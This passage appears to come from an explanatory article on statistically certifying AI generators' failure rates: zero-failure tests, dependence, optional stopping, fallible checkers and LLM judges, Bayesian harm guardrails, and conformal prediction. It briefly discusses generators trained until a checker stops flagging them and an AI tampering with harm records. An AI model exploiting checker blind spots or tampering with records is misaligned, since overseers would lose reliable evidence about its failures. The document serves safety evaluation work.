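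A second experiment estimates how likely a model is to reveal a private email address. For each prompt, a separate program, Beaver, bounds this probability across all the outputs the model could generate, which requires a prefix-closed definition of an admissible output. Lumos then averages over 50 prompts. Because the results are now numbers between 0 and 1, it uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which narrows when the sample variance is small. Over ten such specifications, the interval for the probability that Qwen-3 (4B) keeps the address private averages 0.52 to 0.76. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one output per prompt with the default settings and counted how many kept the address private, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. They attribute the difference to the default decoding scheme, which doesn't cover all possible outputs. A user on those settings would see far fewer leaks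 than the first interval suggests.

### Many outputs from few prompts

The formulas fail if the trials are not independent, and the commonest cause is reusing prompts, as in the earlier test with 100 outputs on each of 10 prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt, m outputs on each prompt multiply the variance of the observed rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

compared with the same number of independent trials. For the generator with ten bad prompts among 1,000, ρ is about 0.1, and m is 100. The variance is 10.8 times larger, so the 1,000 outputs carry about as much information about R as 93 independent ones.

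For a certificate the loss is even greater, because ρ is not known in advance. A tester can safely treat each prompt as one trial and count it as failed if any of its outputs fails. Ten prompts with no failures then give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, whereas treating the 1,000 outputs as independent trials would give 0.003. No valid method could give a tighter bound from such data without further assumptions, because a generator that always fails on 26 percent of prompts and never on the rest has R = 0.26 and would still produce no failures on ten prompts about one time in twenty.

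Testers can avoid dependence between outputs by drawing a new prompt for each one. Lumos does this by starting each run from the same initial state with fresh random numbers. It also requires that outside tools keep no memory between runs, so a language model used as the checker must open a new session each time. Where dependence is unavoidable, the tester has to model it. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) add an unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another, and ask the assessor how confident they are that the dependence is positive or negative.

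### Stopping when the result looks good

The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of samples, n, beforehand. Nazeri and colleagues plot the interval for one prompt as samples accumulate. It narrows steadily until a harmful output appears and then jumps, so a tester who can stop at any time can stop before the next jump.

Extending a test after a failure has a similar effect. Suppose a generator has R = 0.001 and a tester hopes to show that R is lower. If the tester runs 2,995 trials and stops regardless of the result, the chance of a false claim is 5 percent. Suppose instead that the tester continues to 4,740 trials after a first failure, 6,290 after a second and 7,750 after a third, and publishes as soon as the usual 95 percent bound falls below 0.001. The chance of a false claim then rises to almost 11 percent, even though each calculation is correct for its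 own sample size. It approaches 100 percent if the tester can keep extending the test without limit.

A confidence sequence removes the problem. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, for which

P( R ≤ Uₙ for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because all the bounds hold together with this probability, it doesn't matter when or why the tester stops. A tester can build such a sequence by scheduling looks at the data in advance and computing the first bound with error probability δ/2, the second with δ/4, the third with δ/8, and so on. The chance that any of the bounds is false is at most the sum of these numbers, which never exceeds δ. For ε = 0.001, the first look then requires 3,688 clean trials instead of 2,995.

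A generator repaired after a failure is a new generator, so its count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure that results from it.

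### Choosing the best of several systems

If a developer tests 20 candidate systems that each have a failure probability just above 0.001, each system has about a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one system passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, and the developer will want to release a system that passed.

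The correction is the union bound, as for the twenty system prompts earlier, so each candidate gets an error probability of δ/20. At δ = 0.05, each then needs about 5,990 trials without a failure, twice as many as before. The bound holds even if the candidates share prompts and tend to fail together. A developer can also choose a candidate using one batch of data and then test only that candidate on 2,995 fresh trials. This usually requires fewer outputs, since running all 20 systems on 5,990 prompts each takes almost 120,000.

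The chances of error can also add up across several claims about one system. Lumos halves δ in the email experiment because it computes a lower and an upper bound from the same 50 prompts. But Chaudhary and colleagues also state "with 95% confidence" that Qwen-3 reveals an address at least 24 percent of the time, which matches one minus the average upper bound of 0.76 over the ten specifications. If each of ten bounds can fail with probability up to 0.05, the probability that all ten hold is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5. The true confidence is probably much higher, but proving 95 percent this way would require δ = 0.005 for each specification.

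### Extremely low failure rates

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors ran into the limits of counting failures long before anyone tested a chatbot. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that may fail with probability 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

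They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from bugs already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian treats the failure rate itself as uncertain, describes it with a probability distribution called the prior, and updates the distribution as results come in. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they show that the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

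t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Collecting evidence for a median time to failure of 10^9 hours therefore takes 10^9 hours of failure-free operation.

Part of this argument has weakened because a company can now run thousands of copies of a generator at once. With 10,000 copies each producing one output a second, the three billion trials needed for ε = 10^−9 take three and a half days. In a retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They reply that the test equipment and the oracle, their term for the checker, then become the source of doubt. Only a program can check three billion outputs, and if it misses one kind of failure,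 a run with no detected failures is no evidence about that kind. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as the 10^−4 or 10^−5 that others often attribute to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Adding prior evidence to tests

The other reply is that nobody certifies a system on test results alone, since designers also know how they built it and how similar systems have performed. In the Bayesian calculation, such knowledge can have the same effect as hours of testing already completed. But if the target is a median of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the prior must be equivalent to the other 999,000 hours, so the observer must believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins. A good record does not justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who started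 out ignorant should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.9 after eight successes.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask for less from the expert, who has to state only one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the failure probability is at most y. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure. The chance that the next trial fails is then at most

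x + y − xy.

An expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005 can claim only a bound of 0.0105, because the remaining 1 percent of doubt has to allow for certain failure and so contributes 0.01. Fifty clean trials rule out certain failure and make failure probabilities close to 1 very unlikely, which lowers the bound to 0.00057. Without the expert, the same trials support a bound of 0.058 at 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, whereas 0.00057 is a probability of failure that relies on the expert's judgment.

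The figure never falls below y, no matter how long testing continues, because the worst prior places all of the expert's confidence at exactly y. Bishop and colleagues get below this floor by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults, which is reasonable for a simple, formally verified program. This is much harder to defend for a language model because, as Nazeri and colleagues note, its probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero. A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extends the method to tests in which some failures occur, since self-driving cars, unlike reactor protection systems, do fail in operation.

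Bishop and colleagues also describe a case in which engineers relaxed the requirement. The software for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally needed a failure probability of at most 10^−4 per demand, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 10^−3 was enough, partly because the software had a simpler hardware backup for which a lower failure probability could be justified. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and extensive testing afterwards supported the 10^−3 figure with high confidence.

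## Admissible sets known only through examples or a fallible checker

All of these counts took the checker's verdicts as correct. In practice a tester rarely has the admissible set A itself, only a stand-in Â, such as a region fitted to good examples or the set of outputs that a checker passes. An inadmissible output either falls outside Â or gets into it by mistake, so

P(Y ∉ A) ≤ P(Y ∉ Â) + P(Y ∈ Â and Y ∉ A).

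We can call the terms on the right the rejection probability and the slip-through probability. Testing against Â bounds only the rejection probability. If Â accepts all of 2,995 outputs, the rejection probability is below 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. But if 2 percent of the generator's outputs are inadmissible but accepted by Â, the generator's failure probability is at least 0.02, and further testing against Â will not reveal this. In the chest X-ray study, the looser CheXbert rule corresponds to Â and the radiologists' rubric to A.

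A bound on the slip-through probability therefore has to come from outside the test.

### Regions fitted to good examples

Suppose the only evidence about A is a collection of outputs that people have accepted. For outputs that are single numbers, Wilks solved part of the problem in 1941. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) restates his formula: if we sort n examples by size, the k-th smallest is an upper limit that covers at least a share P of the population with probability

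Σ (from j = 0 to k−1) C(n, j) P^j (1−P)^(n−j).

With the largest example as the limit, k = n and the sum is 1 − P^n. Covering 99 percent of the population with 95 percent confidence takes 299 examples, the same number as in the zero-failure test, because the largest example is below the 99th percentile only if all n examples are. Using the smallest and largest examples as lower and upper limits takes 473. The examples must be independent, but their distribution can have any shape. Engineers also use the formula to plan how many measurements to take, as in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017).

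Most outputs have more than one feature. The simplest region for d features is a box, which allows a range of values for each. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) notes that a box is suitable when an object is acceptable if and only if every feature lies within its own range. Suppose we draw n good examples independently and take the smallest box that contains them. How likely is the box to exclude a new good output?

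On each of the 2d sides, mark off the outermost slab that holds a share ε/2d of the good outputs. If every slab contains at least one example, the box reaches into every slab, so everything outside the box lies in some slab and has total probability at most ε. One particular slab stays empty with probability (1 − ε/2d)^n, which is at most e^(−εn/2d). The chance that any of the 2d slabs stays empty is at most 2d·e^(−εn/2d), and keeping this below δ takes

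n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

examples. For d = 2 this is (4/ε) ln(4/δ), the result in the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009).

The formula is sufficient but wasteful, because it adds up 2d separate risks as if they never overlapped. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, plots an exact solution for regions built from blocks. The examples cut the space into n + 1 blocks that each hold the same share of the probability on average, and the region is what remains after discarding m of them. To make a box, we slice off one block per side, so m = 2d. The smallest box around all the examples contains this one, so the guarantee carries over. Murphy's equation then turns out to be the Clopper–Pearson formula with 2d − 1 failures: fitting a box costs as many examples as a test that tolerates 2d − 1 failures. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

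| Features d | Examples by the simple formula | Examples by Murphy's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 473 |
| 2 | 1,753 | 773 |
| 10 | 11,983 | about 2,780 |
| 100 | 165,881 | about 22,400 |
| 1,000 | 2,119,327 | about 207,400 |

The block method requires the analyst to choose the blocks' shape before forming them. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) removes this requirement by using the data to determine the blocks, according to how central each example is.

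In all these results, ε limits how often the region excludes a good output, not how often it includes a bad one. If A really is a box, the smallest box around good examples lies inside it and so contains no bad outputs, but that follows from the assumed shape, not from the number of examples. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the examples are correct prescriptions for patients who weigh between 10 and 100 kilograms. The box allows any dose from 100 to 1,000 milligrams for any weight in that range, including 1,000 milligrams for a 10-kilogram child, ten times the right dose. Adding correct prescriptions can never shrink the box. A generator that wrote this prescription every time would have a rejection probability of 0 and a slip-through probability of 1.

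One response is to look for the smallest region that still holds most of the good outputs. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) define this region using the distribution of the examples, P, and a reference measure μ, such as ordinary volume. The minimum-volume set has the smallest μ among all sets that hold at least a given share of P. In the drug example, it would be a narrow diagonal band that excludes the child's overdose. In an earlier conference version, Scott and Nowak (2005) prove finite-sample bounds that depend on the VC dimension of the candidate sets, a measure of how flexible they are. For boxes in d dimensions, the VC dimension is 2d.

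Minimum volume set methods assume that the reference measure μ is known, but choosing μ here amounts to guessing how bad outputs are distributed. If they were distributed according to μ, the region's share of μ would be the probability that a bad output lands in it. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) shows this guess clearly. It compares one-class methods, which draw a boundary around the good examples alone, with a two-class method that generates artificial points and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the good examples. A language model's wrong answers tend to read much like its right ones, so they are not spread evenly over all possible texts, and a region can occupy a tiny share of the space and still contain most of the model's mistakes.

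### High likelihood in many dimensions

One way to test admissibility is to fit a probability model to the good examples and accept any output with a high likelihood under it. This works tolerably well in one or two dimensions, where most samples lie near the peak of the density, but not in many dimensions, where most samples lie away from it.

In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin, so it peaks at the origin. Since r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that each average 1, it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2,000, or about 45. Samples therefore lie near r = √1,000, about 31.6, and 95 percent of them fall between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density of a typical sample, but the chance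 of a sample within 25 of the origin is below 10^−20 because that region has too little volume to offset its higher density.

If the good outputs were 1,000-pixel images of random noise, a uniform grey square would score best under a likelihood threshold, though it resembles none of them. The same problem occurs with text. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens is "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. The most probable sequence is "a" repeated 1,000 times, which is about 10^70 times more probable than any given sequence with 600 a's. Yet nearly every sample has between 550 and 650 a's.

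We could instead accept only outputs whose likelihood is typical, which for the Gaussian lie in a thin shell around r = 31.6. This rule excludes the grey square but accepts a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero, which is just as unlike the samples. A single number cannot capture everything that makes an output resemble the examples.

### A checker that misses some failures

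Now let Â be the set of outputs that a checker passes. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it flags an output that is in fact inadmissible. The flagged outputs include a share s of the failures, plus any false alarms, so P(flagged) is at least sR and

R ≤ P(flagged) / s.

False alarms loosen this bound, but it remains valid. Substituting the slip-through probability, (1 − s)R, into the two-term inequality gives the same result.

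Suppose the checker flags none of 2,995 outputs, which puts P(flagged) below 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. To measure the checker's sensitivity s, the tester runs it on 20 outputs that people have identified as failures, and it flags all 20. This happens with probability s^20, so the 95 percent lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861. The failure probability is then at most 0.001 / 0.861, or about 0.00116. Each of the two bounds has an error probability of 0.05, so the joint confidence is 90 percent. At 95 percent joint confidence, the bound rises to about 0.0015. If the checker had flagged only 10 of the 20 failures, s could be as low as 0.30, and the 90 percent bound would be 0.0033.

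*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) includes a small audit that we can use to estimate a checker's sensitivity, s. Human annotators and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the same 50 answers against the same reference answers. The annotators marked 43 answers incorrect, and the model also marked 42 of those incorrect. These 43 were not a random sample of failures, because the audit deliberately covered a range of models and types of failure. If they had been, the result would put s at 0.894 or more with 95 percent confidence. The model and the annotators agreed on 48 of the 50 answers, but overall agreement is a poor guide to sensitivity, because a checker that never flags anything would agree with people 98 percent of the time if 2 percent of outputs were failures.

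The weak point of the calculation is the 20 known failures, because sensitivity depends on the failures as well as on the checker. Somebody had to notice these failures, which favours conspicuous ones. Training the generator until the checker stops flagging outputs makes this worse, because it removes the failures that the checker detects and keeps the others. If s were 0.95 on the old failures but 0.1 on the new generator's, 2,995 outputs without a flag would be compatible with a failure probability of 0.01.

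The sound remedy is to have people review a random sample of the new generator's outputs, including those the checker passed. But if one output in a thousand fails, finding 20 failures takes about 20,000 reviews, and a team that could review that many outputs would have little need for the checker.

### Correcting for errors in both directions

When failures are common and the checker raises many false alarms, the bound P(flagged)/s becomes too loose to be useful. If the checker also flags good outputs with probability a, the share of outputs it flags is f = sR + a(1 − R), and solving for R gives

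R = (f − a) / (s − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper reports 10,000 simulations at each of 21 values of the true accuracy, with each simulation using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers with known labels. The simulated judge caught 70 percent of wrong answers and rejected 10 percent of right ones. A 95 percent interval computed from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it close to 95 percent of the time at every value.

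The correction is much less useful when failures are rare. With that judge and a true failure probability of 0.02, the flagged share is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.112, so seven out of eight flags are false alarms. An audit of 200 good outputs would estimate a with a standard error of about 0.021, which becomes 0.035 after division by s − a. This error is larger than the failure probability itself, and collecting more judge verdicts would not reduce it.

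Lee and colleagues also ask when a judge is worth using at all, given that the human labels needed to calibrate it could measure the failure rate directly. If the judge is right with probability q on both good and bad outputs, and the samples are large, their condition for the corrected estimate to have the smaller variance amounts to

R(1 − R) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

The judge has to be right 85 percent of the time at R = 0.5 and 99 percent of the time at R = 0.01, where its error rate must be about as low as the failure rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

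Certification requires only evidence that R is below some limit ε, not an estimate of R. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert this limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. A generator that fails at exactly the rate ε has a flagged share of a + (s − a)ε, and the test passes a generator whose flagged share is below this by at least a safety margin. The margin allows for sampling error in the flagged share and in the estimates of s and a.

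In one example, ε = 0.25, the judge has s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, and the tester has 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human-labelled ones, 25 of which are failures. The limit ε translates to a flagged share of 0.30. If the tester knew s and a exactly, the generator would pass with a flagged share below 0.2925, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 0.241. Because s and a are estimates, the flagged share must be below 0.250, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 0.188. A test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below about 0.179. The 10,000 judge verdicts add very little here because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

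Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing s and a the "oracle gap" and found it in all their experiments. They tested classifiers on two collections of toxic and hateful comments, then tested the language model Alpaca-7B's answers on a safety dataset. Wrongful certification stayed at about the intended 5 percent. Their method passed more of the acceptable systems than human labels alone did, but only when the judge was good.

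Feng and colleagues describe the error control as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem includes an additional error that shrinks only with the square roots of the sample sizes, including the number of human-labelled failures. The formula also fails in the example above. If the judge catches 20 failures out of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 1, the corresponding part of the safety margin is zero, and the test treats s as known to be 1, although the data are consistent with a value of 0.861. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the uncertainty by assuming limits on how bad the judge can be, and estimates the failure rate from a small human-labelled set and a much larger judge-labelled one.

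Prediction-powered inference is the main alternative. It takes the judge's average verdict on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the small one, so it needs no separate estimates of s and a. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it usually had more power than their own test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and it builds nine significance tests on prediction-powered inference instead. For many measures of human-judge agreement, the risk of false positives was highest where agreement counted as "almost perfect".

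The method requires the small calibration set to contain the same share of failures as the large set, as Lee and colleagues show. Suppose a developer fills half the calibration set with failures to measure s. With the judge that catches 70 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of good outputs, the average human verdict is 0.5 and the average judge verdict is 0.4, so the method adds 0.1. If the generator fails 2 percent of the time, the judge flags 0.112 of its outputs and the estimate is 0.212, more than ten times too high. The correction with s and a still gives 0.02, but only if the judge catches the new failures as well as it caught the old ones.

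In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer detected an outcome 11.3 percentage points more often in one experimental condition than in another. Correcting for the scorer's sensitivity and false alarms reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Unlike Feng and colleagues' formula, the calculation did not assume that an observed sensitivity of 100 percent was the true value. It left out a separate audit of 288 cases because the evidence did not support assuming that the scorer made the same errors there.

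### When nobody is sure what counts as harm

All these corrections need people who can recognise a failure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, in which several theories of the world fit the evidence but disagree about what would cause harm. Each theory assigns a probability to any series of observations and a probability of harm to any context x (a situation together with a proposed action). Each theory also starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to those data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

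Their analogy is a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but in a large committee someone will object to every proposal. The compromise is to follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible, which requires a proof that the right member's theory will remain plausible.

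Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δw, however much data arrives. The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior weight, which does not rise on average from one observation to the next because the true theory generates the data. The reciprocal therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar reaches 20 dollars with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise the game would be profitable on average.

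The method then ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If c is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

P(harm given x, under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm given x) under any theory kept.

This holds for every context, not just on average. It also holds simultaneously at all times, like a confidence sequence, and does not need independent data.

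The bound is conservative. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, w is 0.001, and δ = 0.05 requires c below 0.00005. Suppose that after much data, one theory has a weight of 0.9999 and gives a proposed action a harm probability of 0.0001, while another has nearly all the remaining weight and gives the action a harm probability of 0.9. The weighted average of the harm probabilities is about 0.0002, but the bound is 0.9.

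Bengio and colleagues also give a less cautious bound for independent and identically distributed data. It uses the single theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. In this example that is the leading theory, so the bound is 0.0001. But the theorem holds only after an unspecified number of observations. If the second theory were true, the bound would be too low by a factor of 9,000.

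They tested both bounds in a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which are known, and an unknown subset of the ten pays out. The reward is the number of paying features on the chosen arm plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The 1,024 possible subsets are the theories. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit. They ran 10,000 games per setting. With a small c, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of c did about as well as averaging over the theories.

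With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem gives a guarantee at δ = 0.05 only if c is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if c is above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore applies only at the cautious end of the range. When c was large, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of explosion was one half.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls this assuming "a sufficiently broad prior", and notes that the experiments used toy settings in which the Bayesian calculation can be exact. Bengio and colleagues show what happens without this assumption, using a fair coin and only two theories, that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by equal amounts. The weights never settle, and each theory comes close to certainty infinitely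 often. If the two theories put heads at 0.7 and 0.3, and heads stands for harm, the guardrail would sometimes use 0.3 as an upper bound on a risk of 0.5. The theorems also need a countable list of theories, so they would need further work to treat even one unknown probability as a continuous quantity. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on an online forum, regards these assumptions as the research frontier, not an embarrassment. That seems fair for a first theorem, but nobody could yet use the bound to certify a real system. The system's designers would have to assign a value to w without knowing which theory is true, and then approximate the weights with a neural network whose own errors the bound does not cover.

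Bengio and colleagues raise the further difficulty that data about harm come from a recording process, which is itself a fallible checker. Suppose one theory is that a variable marks when harm occurs, and another is that it marks when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions and no amount of data can separate them. After the first unrecorded harm, the data favour the wrong theory. Their partial answer is to act while the records are still accurate. A small enough c will then very probably keep both theories, and if the true one counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

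## Conformal prediction for sets of outputs

The methods so far leave the generator unchanged and bound how often it fails. Conformal prediction gives the user a set of answers rather than one, and makes the set large enough that the chance of missing a right answer stays below a chosen rate α. The method began with tasks in which a program can list every possible answer, and the mathematics is easiest to follow there.

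### The rank argument

Suppose a hospital routes patients' messages to 20 departments, and a trained classifier gives each department a probability. Staff have recorded the right department for 99 calibration messages. The score of a message is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right department, so a worse prediction gets a higher score. The hospital uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold. If this is 0.85, the set for a new message contains every department with a probability of at least 0.15. The set might contain one department if the message is clear, or several if it is confusing.

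Suppose the new message were scored as well. The right department is in the set whenever this new score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when the new score ranks 90th or lower among all 100. If the 100 messages are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability of this is 90/100.

With n calibration examples and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

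k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer, is then k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it. At α = 0.1, fewer than nine examples are too few, because k is then larger than n and the set has to contain everything.

The result, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues credit to Vovk and colleagues (1999), holds regardless of the classifier's quality. A useless classifier gets the same coverage as a good one, but with much larger sets. This version is called split conformal prediction because the calibration examples must be separate from those used to train the classifier.

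### One calibration set may fall short

The 90 percent is an average over the new message and the calibration messages. A hospital calibrates once and applies the same threshold to thousands of messages, so it needs to know how far its own coverage could be from the average.

If the messages are independent draws from one population and the scores are continuous, the share of the population that scores below each calibration message is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The hospital's coverage is the 90th smallest of 99 such shares, so it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution (in general, Beta(k, n + 1 − k) for the kth smallest of n), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 46 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 0.90, and about 6 percent give coverage below 0.85. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

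A PAC guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. A higher threshold achieves this. We choose the smallest k for which

P( Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − k ) ≤ δ,

where Bin(n, ε) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability ε. This is the Clopper–Pearson condition again, with the n − k calibration scores above the threshold counted as failed tests. For n = 99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most four scores may lie above the threshold, so the hospital uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. With only 29 examples, it has to use the largest.

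As the calibration set grows, α can be set closer to the target error rate and still give the extra confidence. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, calculate the α that ordinary conformal prediction needs to guarantee an error rate of at most 0.10 with 95 percent confidence. It is 0.053 with 113 examples and 0.090 with 4,486. The PAC version requires independent examples, whereas the rank argument needs only exchangeable ones.

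### Bounding an expected loss

Some mistakes vary in severity. A summary that leaves out one in ten important findings is better than one that leaves out nine in ten. Conformal risk control, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the rank argument to any loss between 0 and 1.

Let L_i(λ) be the loss on example i at setting λ, where a larger λ makes the output more cautious and never increases the loss on any example. The rule takes the smallest λ for which

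( L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the loss on the new example, which is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If we knew this loss, we could choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The actual rule uses 1 for the new loss, so its λ is never smaller than this one. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

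If the loss is 1 when the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, then n = 99 and α = 0.1 allow at most nine misses, which gives the 90th smallest score again. For a graded loss, the bound still limits only the average loss. An expected loss of 0.1 could mean that every summary omits a tenth of the findings or that one summary in ten omits all of them.

### Why text blocks the standard recipe

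Conformal prediction builds its set by scoring every possible answer and keeping those that score well enough. This is easy with 20 departments but impossible with 10^640 token sequences. A developer can sample answers from the generator instead, but the samples may not include a right one. There is also no single right answer to score.

Methods for generators avoid this problem by applying the rank argument to a number instead of a text. Let K be the number of samples it takes to get an admissible output from the generator on a given prompt. If K was at most 7 on 90 of 99 calibration prompts, then seven samples on a new prompt will include an admissible output with probability at least 0.90, however many texts are possible.

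Taking the same number of samples for every prompt is wasteful, though. Easy prompts need one or two, and many of the seven outputs may be near-duplicates or obviously poor.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, let the outputs themselves determine when to stop. Their method, CLM, draws one output at a time and makes three decisions, each with its own threshold:

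1. It rejects the output if its estimated quality is too low. The estimate is usually the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
2. It rejects the output if it is too similar to one already in the set.
3. Otherwise it adds the output, and it stops if its confidence in the whole set is high enough. The measure of confidence may be the number of samples, the best quality score in the set, or the sum of the scores.

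Sampling also stops after a fixed maximum, which was 20 in the experiments.

The rank argument works for one threshold but not for three, so Quach and colleagues use a procedure called Learn Then Test. It treats each combination of thresholds as a candidate and counts the calibration prompts for which the final set contains no admissible output. Suppose one combination fails on 4 of 99 prompts. If its true failure rate were above 0.1, the probability of 4 or fewer failures would be at most 0.025. This is below δ = 0.05, so the combination passes the test.

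Testing many combinations brings back the problem of choosing the best of several systems. With ten values for each threshold there are 1,000 combinations, and under a union bound only a combination with no failures on the 99 prompts would pass. CLM avoids this by using part of the calibration data to rank the combinations from most to least promising, then testing them in that order on the rest of the data and stopping at the first one that fails its test. CLM can certify a bad combination only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so CLM doesn't need to divide δ among the tests. The developer can use any combination that passed, and CLM picks one that keeps both the sets and the number of wasted samples small.

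The method gives a PAC guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the set for a new prompt contains an admissible output with probability at least 1 − ε. The prompts must be drawn independently from a single distribution, which rules out successive turns of a conversation, and the sampled outputs for each calibration prompt must be checked for admissibility. The guarantee still holds if the checker is too strict, because wrongly rejecting an output during calibration, as when an exact comparison rejects "It's Rome", only makes the thresholds more cautious. It may not hold if the checker is too lenient, like the looser rule for chest X-ray reports.

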